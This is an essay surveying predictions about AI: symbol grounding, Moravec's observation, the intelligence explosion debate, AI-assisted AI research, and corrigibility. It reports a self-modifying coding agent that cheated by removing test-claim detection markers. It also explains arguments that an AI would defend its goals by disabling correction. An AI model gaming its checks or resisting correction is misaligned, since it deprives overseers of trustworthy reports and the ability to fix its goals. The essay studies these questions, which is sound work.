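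A common objection to Searle's Chinese room is that the person in the room is only part of a larger system, and that the system understands. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and then the system would contain nothing that wasn't in him. But this assumes that he would understand whatever any part of him understood, which the objection denies.

Searle did not think a body would help. If his Chinese room were inside a robot, the camera would just send him more symbols. He thought a machine needs causal powers equal to those of a brain. Harnad thought the argument fails against a robot, because a camera does something physical that a person can't take over by following a program, so the person in the room would not be doing everything the robot does.

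Harnad's best-known argument is about where a machine's symbols could get their meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese, so that every definition leads to more definitions. A person who already speaks another language might manage it, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts. Harnad thought learning Chinese this way would be impossible for someone with no first language, even with all of Chinese literature to study.

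His solution was to connect a basic set of words to the senses and use those words to define the others. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then identify one at first sight. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examined how many words must be learned outside the dictionary. Philippe Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues later estimated in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016) that about 1 percent of a dictionary's words could be enough to define the rest.

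*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad criticised only symbolic AI, while Searle's argument also covers neural networks. Harnad proposed that a neural network should learn the connection between names and things. But that network would learn from sensory input, which a network trained only on text lacks, so the dictionary problem seems to apply to the text-trained network as well. Harnad added in a footnote that this was a problem for models of the mind and not for AI in general, because a machine might perform well with symbols that meant nothing to it. His 1990 argument, unlike his 1991 prediction, therefore doesn't imply that a text-only machine will fail at anything.

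### Colours and places in text

Researchers have since tried something close to the codebreaker's task. For *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), Alexis Conneau and colleagues gave a program a large amount of text in two languages, with no dictionary and no translated sentences. The program represented each word as a vector based on the words that tend to appear near it, then searched for a rotation that lined up one language's vectors with the other's. Its first choice of translation was right for about 82 percent of the English words it translated into Spanish and about a third of those it translated into Chinese. This works because the words for "dog", "bark" and "tail" occur in similar patterns in different languages.

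Text shows a good deal about how word meanings relate to one another. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Mostafa Abdou and colleagues used colour words to test whether those relations match what people see. They compared the vectors for colour words in BERT and similar models, which had learned only from text, with a standard colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

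A model could represent the relations among colours correctly and still not connect the word "red" to the right one. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested how much help a model needs to make that connection. They gave text-only models a few dozen colour names, each with a code for the amounts of red, green and blue light, and asked the models to name other codes. They did the same for directions, using small grids of numbers to show positions. The largest version of GPT-3 had some success with colours and directions that were not among the examples, and it did much better than small models. It still succeeded when Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole space, but not when they shuffled the labels at random. This suggests that it relied on how the words relate to one another rather than on remembered pairs.

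Text also contains a lot of geography. For *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places and recorded their internal vectors. They then fitted a linear probe, which predicts latitude and longitude as weighted sums of the numbers in each vector. For the largest model, the probe explained about 90 percent of the variation in position among places around the world that they hadn't used to fit it. It did much worse within New York City. The training text may also have included many of the coordinates, so the models didn't necessarily infer the map from descriptions.

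People who have been blind from birth also have to learn about colour largely from what others say. In *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021), Judy Kim and colleagues found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to give an object's usual colour, such as yellow for a banana. But both groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. They expected two bananas or two stop signs to be the same colour, and were less sure about two cars.

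### Finding a board behind the moves

Harnad's dictionary learner goes from symbol to symbol without reaching what they refer to. A network trained on a board game is in a similar position, and because the game is simple, researchers can check exactly what the network has learned.

For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip each other's. The network received only lists of moves, with an arbitrary symbol for each square and no indication that there was a board. After training, the move it considered most likely was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. The researchers also trained a network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. Its top choice was illegal only 0.02 percent of the time,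 so memorising games can't explain the result.

They then trained small networks, called probes, to tell from the Othello network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The probes misclassified 1.7 percent of squares, compared with 26 percent when the Othello network was untrained. Finally, they altered the internal activity to match a different board. The Othello network began predicting moves that were legal on the altered board, which is good evidence that it uses the board it has worked out.

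A network can therefore infer from symbols what determines their order, at least when the symbols contain enough information. A list of Othello moves fully determines the board position, while text leaves out much of what its writers saw and felt.

A network can also predict well from an inaccurate map. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Keyon Vafa and colleagues, 2024) tested a transformer trained on taxi routes through New York, written as lists of turns. The turns it suggested were nearly always possible, but the street map reconstructed from its predictions included streets that don't exist. Closing 1 percent of the real streets reduced the transformer's accuracy from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent.

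### Ratings of 4,442 words

The most direct evidence on which parts of meaning text leaves out comes from *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, which Qihui Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They used two earlier surveys in which a total of about 4,300 people had rated English words on many scales. Some scales had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant a thing is. Others measured how much people experience it through a particular sense, such as smell, or through actions with a part of the body, such as the foot. Xu and colleagues had several models from OpenAI and Google rate 4,442 of the words in the same way.

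The models agreed with people most on the scales unrelated to the senses, less on the sensory scales, and least on the scales about action. Models also trained on images agreed with people more on the scales related to vision. Writers probably seldom mention which parts of the body people use, because readers already know.

This is close to the test French proposed, except that it uses real words. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* (2001) reports that a program that counted how often words occur near each other failed even simple questions of the kind French proposed. The models of 2025 did far better, but an interrogator who had polled people beforehand could probably still have identified them by asking about feet and hands.

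Models trained on text do better with practical advice. *PIQA* (2019), by Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, asks which of two methods would work for an everyday task, such as separating an egg yolk with a plastic bottle. People got about 95 percent right, and the best model at the time got 77 percent. GPT-3 later reached about 82 percent, although OpenAI warned that some of the questions might have been in its training text. People had written down much of the knowledge that Dreyfus thought nobody could set out as a theory. It was in millions of recipes and repair guides, and nobody had to organise it into rules. But choosing the right method doesn't show that a model can carry it out.

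Learning from pictures doesn't provide everything that text lacks either. In *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, Moore (2022) expected a model trained on text and still images to do badly when asked whether someone could remove a particular block from a tower without toppling it. Models have improved greatly since then, but failures of visual perception still caused most of their errors on *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a set of questions that people find easy.

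### Moravec's observation

The roboticist Hans Moravec, by contrast, predicted that machines could have some abilities without others. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them so good at it that people don't notice the difficulty. Abstract thought is recent, and Moravec called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought".

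Dreyfus had noticed much the same thing in 1972. He listed the abilities that programmers had struggled to reproduce as pattern recognition, which people share with animals, and language. He thought further progress was unlikely on a machine that could transcribe whatever people said, which any phone can now do. He was also pessimistic about robots playing ping-pong, because the computer would have to finish calculating before the ball arrived. The computer scientist Seymour Papert mocked an earlier version of this argument in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024), a team at Google DeepMind reported that its robot arm had won 13 of 29 matches against people. It beat every beginner and lost to every advanced player.

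By late 2026, language models could also control robots. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave several of them a simulated humanoid robot and ten tasks. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is impressive for a general-purpose model and would have surprised anyone who thought that skill with words was no help with action. But the result came out in November 2026, the same month that Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The gap that Moravec described remains, though measuring it precisely would require people's scores on the same ten tasks.

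Models made for robots do better on narrower jobs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate. With that success rate, a robot handling one part a minute would fail about once every 25 minutes. Factory parts are also similar and sit in similar places all day, whereas a one-year-old copes with new rooms and toys.

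Moravec's observation has held up better than his explanation. Networks became good at recognising objects in photographs several years before they could write a coherent page. If older abilities were always harder for machines, fluent language should have come well before reliable object recognition. The supply of training data seems to explain the order better. Developers had billions of photographs and trillions of words, but Open X-Embodiment, a large shared collection of robot recordings from 2023, contained only about a million examples. A program can also practise mathematics millions of times and check every answer, while a robot has to practise in real time and can break things.

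Robots may catch up quickly if data is the obstacle, though Brooks doubts they will. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that developers are training robots mainly on video, which leaves out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and people with numb fingertips take several times as long to light a match. His claim that skilled hands need a sense of touch is much narrower than the one he made in 1991, and it doesn't extend to language.

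### What text supplied and what Searle left open

The claim that a machine needs a body to use language has failed. The clearest counterexample is LLaMa-3.1-405B, which learned only from text and still passed the five-minute Turing test when prompted to adopt a persona. Simon was right that flexible thinking could come before flexible movement.

Dreyfus's argument holds up better as a claim about rules. He was right that programmers would not produce common sense by writing down facts one at a time. He later held that simulated neural networks share important features of the way experience shapes human perception. But those networks run on ordinary digital computers, and in 1965 he had expected that an entirely different sort of computer would be needed.

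Harnad set no time limit on his conversation, and French wanted an interrogator who had prepared by polling people, so five minutes with an undergraduate doesn't fully test either prediction. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad admitted that ChatGPT's abilities surprised him but still denied that it understands. He suggested that its words connect to the world indirectly, through the people who wrote its training text, who had seen and touched the things they described. This revised claim is plausible. The text contains so much about colours and places because its writers had senses, and the machine didn't need its own. The indirect connection is weakest for things people seldom write down, such as how they use their hands and feet.

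These results don't affect Searle's argument, which would be no stronger or weaker if the models' ratings had matched people's on every scale. Giving a model a body wouldn't settle the matter for him either. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, give the example of a model that can use the word "tickle" correctly in every sentence but has never felt one. They also cite a 2022 survey that asked language researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense. Of the 480 who answered, 51 percent said yes and 49 percent said no.

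## The claim that a machine able to program would rapidly redesign itself

The claims about chess, language and meaning concerned what a machine needs before it can do something, whereas the claim about programming predicted what would happen once a machine could program. A program that can write programs might write a better version of itself, which might then write a better one still. Some writers expected this to take a machine from roughly human ability to far beyond it within weeks, or even hours.

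### Good's argument

The best-known early version comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. With an unstated step filled in as step 4, his argument is:

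1. Suppose people build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine is better than people at designing machines.
4. People managed to design the ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer can design something better than that.
5. Its successor can do the same, and so on, which produces an "intelligence explosion."

Step 3 follows from the definition. Step 5 is less secure, because each improvement might be smaller than the last. The argument also sets no timescale, so an improvement could take a day or a decade.

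Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which was a better guess about how AI would work than most people made in the next forty years. He was less accurate about timing, since he thought such a machine would more likely than not exist by the end of the twentieth century.

### Starting from a seed

Good's argument started from a machine that outperforms people at everything. A seed AI, a hand-written program that understands and rewrites its own source code, seemed to need much less ability at the start. It would only have to program well enough to make its first few improvements, and those improvements would give it the rest of its intelligence.

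In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that a program with something like a sense for code might have a large advantage over human programmers. People have a visual cortex, but no part of the human brain evolved for reading code.

Yudkowsky hoped to build a seed AI himself. In 2006, the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was asking for money on its website to build one.

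Writers on seed AI had little interest in systems that learn by trial and error. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm set aside the reinforcement learning agents of the day, whose only goal is to maximize reward. They suggested in a footnote that such an agent might never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train the language models that help with AI research.

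### Yudkowsky against Hanson

Between 2008 and 2013 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about how an intelligence explosion would go. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts, a transcript of a live debate and a technical report by Yudkowsky. They used "foom" to mean a sudden, local jump in ability. Yudkowsky meant that the jump would take weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and that one AI would leave the rest of the world behind.

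Yudkowsky thought that perhaps ten important insights, or as few as one or two, separated existing AI from a system that could redesign itself. He estimated that a mind as clever as a person's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even from 1996, so he thought a small team with the right ideas could build such a system in a basement. His main precedent was human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he thought most of the difference in ability came from better algorithms.

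Hanson answered with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools that help to improve one another. It keeps its improvements secret until it is productive enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work, then described the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed without becoming radically productive, even at improving its own tools.

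Hanson concluded that a tool needs a few key insights and thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He expected AI to improve in the same way, with many companies sharing the gains. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's process was not recursive enough. The mouse helped Engelbart's team work, but it didn't give them better brains for inventing the next tool, whereas a self-improving AI would change the system that does the inventing.

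### When each improvement speeds up the next

Yudkowsky opened his 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, with Good's paragraph and treated it as a question about growth, asking how much extra ability a machine gets by reinvesting the ability it already has.

Suppose a machine repeatedly redesigns itself, doubling its speed each time, and the first redesign takes 12 months. How long later redesigns take depends on how much harder each new improvement is to find.

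| | Work needed stays the same | Work doubles each time | Work quadruples each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First redesign | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 1.5 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| Fifth | 3 weeks | 12 months | 192 months |
| All five | just under 2 years | 5 years | 31 years |

If the work multiplies by $r$ each time, every redesign takes $r/2$ times as long as the one before. When $r$ is less than 2, the times add up to a finite total however many redesigns there are:

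$$12 + 12\left(\frac{r}{2}\right) + 12\left(\frac{r}{2}\right)^2 + \dots = \frac{12}{1-r/2}\ \text{months}$$

With $r = 1$ the total is 24 months, so the machine's speed would grow without limit within two years unless something else stopped it. With $r = 1.5$ the total is 48 months. An explosion can therefore still happen when improvements get harder to find, as long as the machine's ability grows faster than the difficulty.

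The example assumes that a cleverer machine can speed up every part of the work. Suppose instead that six months of each redesign go into experiments and a training run on hardware that stays the same. Even if finding improvements never gets harder, the redesigns then take 12, 9, 7.5, 6.75 and about 6.4 months. No redesign can take less than six months, so growth is steady, not explosive. This is largely why it matters whether AI progress depends on insights, which a fast thinker can have quickly, or on computing power, which somebody has to build.

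### Scoring the debate in 2023

In 2023 a LessWrong member searched the 700 pages of the debate for predictions that later events had tested. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges each prediction by whose readers would have been less surprised by what happened.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer to the truth, in the reviewer's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
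| Which comes first, AI or a computer copy of a human brain? | AI | Slightly favoured the copy | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, once designs become similar | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one system help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Can a good design do without most human knowledge? | Largely | No | Hard to call |
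| Does progress come from a few big insights? | Yes | No, from many small ones | Hanson, on one reading |

The item on computing power matters most for the basement scenario. AlexNet succeeded in 2012 largely because its makers ran an old kind of network on graphics chips, which let them make it much bigger. For years afterwards, most gains depended on larger training runs.

The evidence is mixed on how much AI systems need human knowledge. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human Go player without studying human games, which Yudkowsky took as support for his view. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for narrow tools to progress quickly without much human content. Language models, which are far more general, start by learning from an enormous amount of human writing.

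The reviewer concluded that "Hanson probably does a little better than Yudkowsky", and that a reader who weighted the topics differently could reasonably call it a draw or a clear win for Hanson. The reviewer had skimmed parts of the debate and warned that the most likely error was overlooking a prediction.

Other readers objected to several of the scores. One, commenting on the score for sharing, pointed out that developers usually train a new model from scratch rather than reuse an old one. Averaging the weights of two networks can combine what they know, but generally only if both started from the same partly trained network. Two language models trained separately can learn from each other's writing, as people do, but can't directly swap knowledge. Hanson seems to have been right that designs would converge and that good ideas would spread between companies, while Yudkowsky was partly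 right that separate systems would have difficulty exchanging their contents.

Hanson also made some bad predictions that the scoring left out. He expected AI that could read Cyc's database long before AI that could read ordinary human writing. He also called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical design could create human-level intelligence. Language models have refuted the first prediction and made the second look very doubtful. Yudkowsky has said that history treated him better than it treated Hanson. A reviewer of the post commented that a prediction "might have been astrology the whole time" if people still argue about how it turned out.

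None of the seven items tests whether an AI would rapidly redesign itself ("foom"). They concern things that would make foom more or less likely. In 2023 no AI system was doing much to improve AI, but several have done so since, in very different ways.

### What a model can change about itself

People use "self-modification" for at least four things. An AI system might change its own weights, write its own training data, rewrite the ordinary software that runs it, or do research for the company that will train its successor.

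**Changing its own weights.** A model can write material for its own training, but it can't edit its weights directly as a programmer edits code, because there are billions of them and nobody knows what most of them do. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a small model write notes on the implications of a passage. A training program then used the notes to adjust the model's weights. The model next answered questions about the passage without seeing it, and the researchers rewarded the style of notes that led to the best answers.

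The model got 32.7 percent of the questions right before studying and 33.5 percent after training on the passage alone. With its own notes it got 47.0 percent, slightly more than with notes by the much larger GPT-4.1. As it studied more passages, though, it began to forget the earlier ones. It had become better at studying, but it could not change the training procedure, which the researchers had designed.

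*STaR* (2022), by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, describes a way for a model to write its own training data. The model attempts many problems and writes out its reasoning. A program keeps the attempts that reached the right answer, trains the model on them and repeats the process. On a test of common-sense questions, a small model trained this way scored 72.5 percent, compared with 60.0 percent when trained on the answers alone. Developers now do something similar on a much larger scale when they reward models for solving mathematics and programming tasks.

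Training a model on its own output depends on checking the answers. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that models get worse when each generation learns indiscriminately from the output of the last. Rare facts and phrasings disappear first. Self-training is therefore easiest in subjects where an external check, such as a proof checker, can separate good work from bad.

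The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, looks most like a seed AI. It is a coding agent that edits its own source code, which is the software around the language model. In each round, the system picks an earlier version of the agent, which looks at tasks it failed and proposes a change to its own program. The system then tests the new version and archives it if it still works. After 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a test made of real bug reports, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. Its changes included better tools for editing files.

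The underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout, so the agent, unlike a seed AI, was only finding better ways to use a fixed amount of ability. When the researchers asked it to stop claiming that it had run tests it had not run, one version cheated by removing the markers they used to detect such claims.

### AI research inside the companies

Most of the effect on AI progress has come from models doing research and engineering for the companies that make them. An early example was AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. It uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to a program, tests the changes automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7 percent of the company's computing power. It also sped up one important calculation in Gemini's training by 23 percent, which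 cut total training time by 1 percent.

Gemini helped to train Gemini, which is recursive. But saving 1 percent on a training run doesn't make the next model noticeably better at finding such savings, so the feedback loop was far too weak to cause an intelligence explosion.

AI's contribution has since grown. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's own software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Engineers also do work other than writing code. If writing code took up half of an engineer's time and now took none, the engineer would finish projects only twice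 as fast.

In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Such polls are weak evidence. METR (2026), an independent group that tests AI models, criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and question framing, and added that people judge these effects poorly. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster, but their tasks had taken 19 percent longer with AI.

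Tests with a fixed goal are more informative. Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents work on the open research problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measured how far they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem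 and the scoring method. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

Choosing what to work on is still mainly a human job, though models are improving at a related skill. Anthropic found 129 moments at which one of its researchers had made a poor choice, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It judged the suggestion better 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent of the time for the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the comparison favors the models, and the improvement between the two is more meaningful than either score.

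### Twice the pace

Anthropic sells these models and chose which figures to publish, so outside evidence is valuable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, examined internal data and took no payment.

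METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 would not have surprised it. It also guessed, while very uncertain, that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the increase. If so, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one, and AI was multiplying that by roughly 1.7. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change.

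The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale combining the results of many tests. Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR could also publish only part of its case, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

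Epoch AI's public index shows fast but fairly steady progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous one and ahead of that trend. This is an acceleration, but much smaller than the jump Yudkowsky described.

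The lead didn't last long either. About a week later, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that OpenAI's new model had roughly tied it. If one project were pulling away from the rest of the world, its rivals could not catch up so quickly. Public scores may hide a larger gap, because the leading companies have stronger unreleased models.

These measurements may become less useful when they matter most. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, another METR publication, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the skills involved in AI research are getting harder to measure. METR's tests showed that Claude Mythos Preview could complete software tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, which was close to the limit of what the tests could measure.

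### How the prediction came out

The claim that a machine able to program would redesign itself within weeks has failed. OpenAI's Codex could write short working programs in 2021, and by 2026 models were writing most of the code at leading AI companies. AI improved faster over those five years than most technologies do, but each new model still took a large company months of work and a great deal of computing power. Models learned to program from the huge amount of code that people had written, and then from practice on tasks that a computer could check, rather than from a special sense for code.

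No language model is a seed AI, because none understands its own design, so a defender could say the prediction doesn't apply to them. But if the prediction covers only machines that understand and can redesign their own minds, the ability to program was never enough for rapid self-redesign, and the prediction is much weaker.

The claim held in a changed form. AI is largely software, so a machine that can program can help build better AI, as Good and Yudkowsky both expected. By late 2026, language models were probably doing so fast enough to change the overall pace of AI progress. But the process depends on companies, data centres and human researchers, which is closer to what Hanson described. It also resembles the version of the worked example in which training runs and experiments take up part of every redesign.

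Hanson thought AI would improve slowly because progress requires thousands of small insights from a large community. That argument is less reassuring than it once seemed. Anthropic agrees that most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, but its models now do this kind of work well. A company can also run thousands of copies of a model at once, so one company might assemble something like the community that Hanson thought only a whole industry could provide.

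Good's argument is untested, because no machine yet surpasses people in all intellectual activities. Several organisations think the conditions for it may be approaching. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI has said it sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by July. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calculates that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but people still chose the research directions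 during the period it examined.

The fast version could still prove right about a later stage. The clearest sign would be that the pace kept doubling, in ever shorter periods and without a matching increase in computing power. That would mean ability was growing faster than the difficulty of improving it. For Yudkowsky's local version, one company would also have to get so far ahead that its competitors could not catch up by copying its methods or buying more chips. At some point the models would also have to take over choosing what to investigate, because otherwise the process would be limited by how fast people can read results and make decisions.

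## The claim that moral understanding comes only with the power to resist correction

A machine that redesigned itself within weeks would leave its makers little time to correct its goals. Several of the writers who predicted such a machine also expected it to start with no grasp of human morality and learn it along the way. By the time it understood what people wanted, it might be powerful enough to stop them from changing its goals.

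Few people stated this claim as a law, and Bostrom hedged it twice in *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 20*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, quotes the passage. Bostrom wrote that an unintelligent agent "might" be unable to understand or even represent any value that matters to people, while a superintelligent one "may" be able to "resist our attempt to meddle with its motivation system." This wording leaves room for a long period in which a machine understands human values and people can still correct it. But if Bostrom had expected that period to last for years, waiting for it would have been an obvious plan.

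The prediction is that a machine will come to understand human morality only shortly before it can resist correction, or after that. A machine understands morality if it can tell, about as well as an ordinary adult, what people would approve of or object to. It can resist correction if it can stop its developers from changing its goals. A failed attempt doesn't count, because the developers remain in control. The prediction is false if a machine understands morality for years while its developers continue to correct it.

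### Why people expected understanding to come late

Bostrom imagined a programmer who wants to give a seed AI the goal of making people happy. No programming language has a term for happiness, so the programmer has to define it using other terms, then define those, until the definitions consist only of arithmetic and locations in the computer's memory.

A definition that is nearly right can still be disastrous. Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky and Bensinger at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses an example in *The Value Learning Problem* (2015). In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training a program to recognise happy faces and voices, and then building a machine that produces as many of them as possible. Soares argues that such a machine would mostly make tiny, cheap dolls that set off the recogniser.

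The arithmetic is simple. With $M$ kilograms of material and $s$ kilograms per figure, the machine can make

$$N = \frac{M}{s}$$

figures. Seventy tonnes is the weight of about 1,000 adults, or of 7 million dolls at ten grams each. The goal mentions only the number of happy-looking figures, so the machine makes $s$ as small as the recogniser allows. Forbidding dolls would only send it to the next-best way of raising the count, such as drugging people. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

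It would be safer to let the machine learn what happiness is and then tell it to use that knowledge. In a 2013 essay, Bensinger explained why he thought this would come too late:

1. A superintelligence will understand what people mean by "be friendly".
2. Programmers have to write the first version's goals before it understands anything of the kind.
3. So those goals depend on the programmers' own imperfect definitions.
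4. The machine improves itself in whatever way serves the goals it has.
5. When it finally understands what the programmers meant, it has no reason to adopt that as its goal, unless its original goals already told it to.

He also considered telling the first version to switch to friendly values once it was clever enough to understand them. But the programmers would still have to define which values to switch to, which is the original problem.

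The argument depends on step 2. Bensinger called rewriting software and working out what humanity truly wants "two different skills", and he gave three reasons to expect the programming skill first. Far more people were working on general AI than on its values. Intelligence is useful for almost any purpose, so people would want to build it whatever they cared about. And a program that is slightly better than people at improving AI can build on its own success, whereas a program with half-good values is as likely to make them worse as better. If so, a machine would already be rewriting itself by the time it understood morality.

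His standard for the moral skill was very high. He wrote about extrapolating human preferences *perfectly*, which he said people can't do either. An ordinary adult's understanding of right and wrong is a much lower standard, and the dispute that began ten years later was partly about which of the two he and his colleagues had needed.

### Why a machine might refuse correction

The other half of the claim is that a powerful machine would defend its goals, including bad ones. Soares described how this could happen to a machine that learns its values from examples and currently gives the dolls a high rating:

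1. The machine predicts that further examples would lower its rating of dolls.
2. It predicts that it would then make fewer dolls.
3. By its present ratings, a future with fewer dolls is worse.
4. It is able to remove the part of its program that learns from examples.
5. It picks the action with the highest rating, so it removes that part.

Soares called tolerating correction *corrigibility*, and wrote that nobody had a complete proposal for building a machine with this property. His argument applies only to a machine that compares possible futures and can understand and alter its own workings. It does not apply, for example, to a chess program that cannot represent being reprogrammed and so will never resist it.

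Together the two halves produce what Bostrom called the value-loading problem, of how to get an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. *Superintelligence 20* lists the methods he considered first:

- *Explicit representation:* write the values in code by hand.
- *Evolutionary selection:* generate many programs and keep those whose values seem desirable.
- *Reinforcement learning:* reward the machine when it does what people want.
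- *Associative value accretion:* copy the way people seem to acquire values from experience.
- *Motivational scaffolding:* give the machine simple temporary goals, and replace them once it has the concepts to understand the real ones.

Scaffolding depends most directly on timing. The programmers have to wait until the machine can represent the new goals, but if they wait too long, it may protect the old ones. The reading group's notes include the question of why anyone would switch the machine on before it understood human values. The suggested answer is that it would have to interact with the world for a time to learn about it, and would need some motive while it did so.

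### Davis and Loosemore disagree

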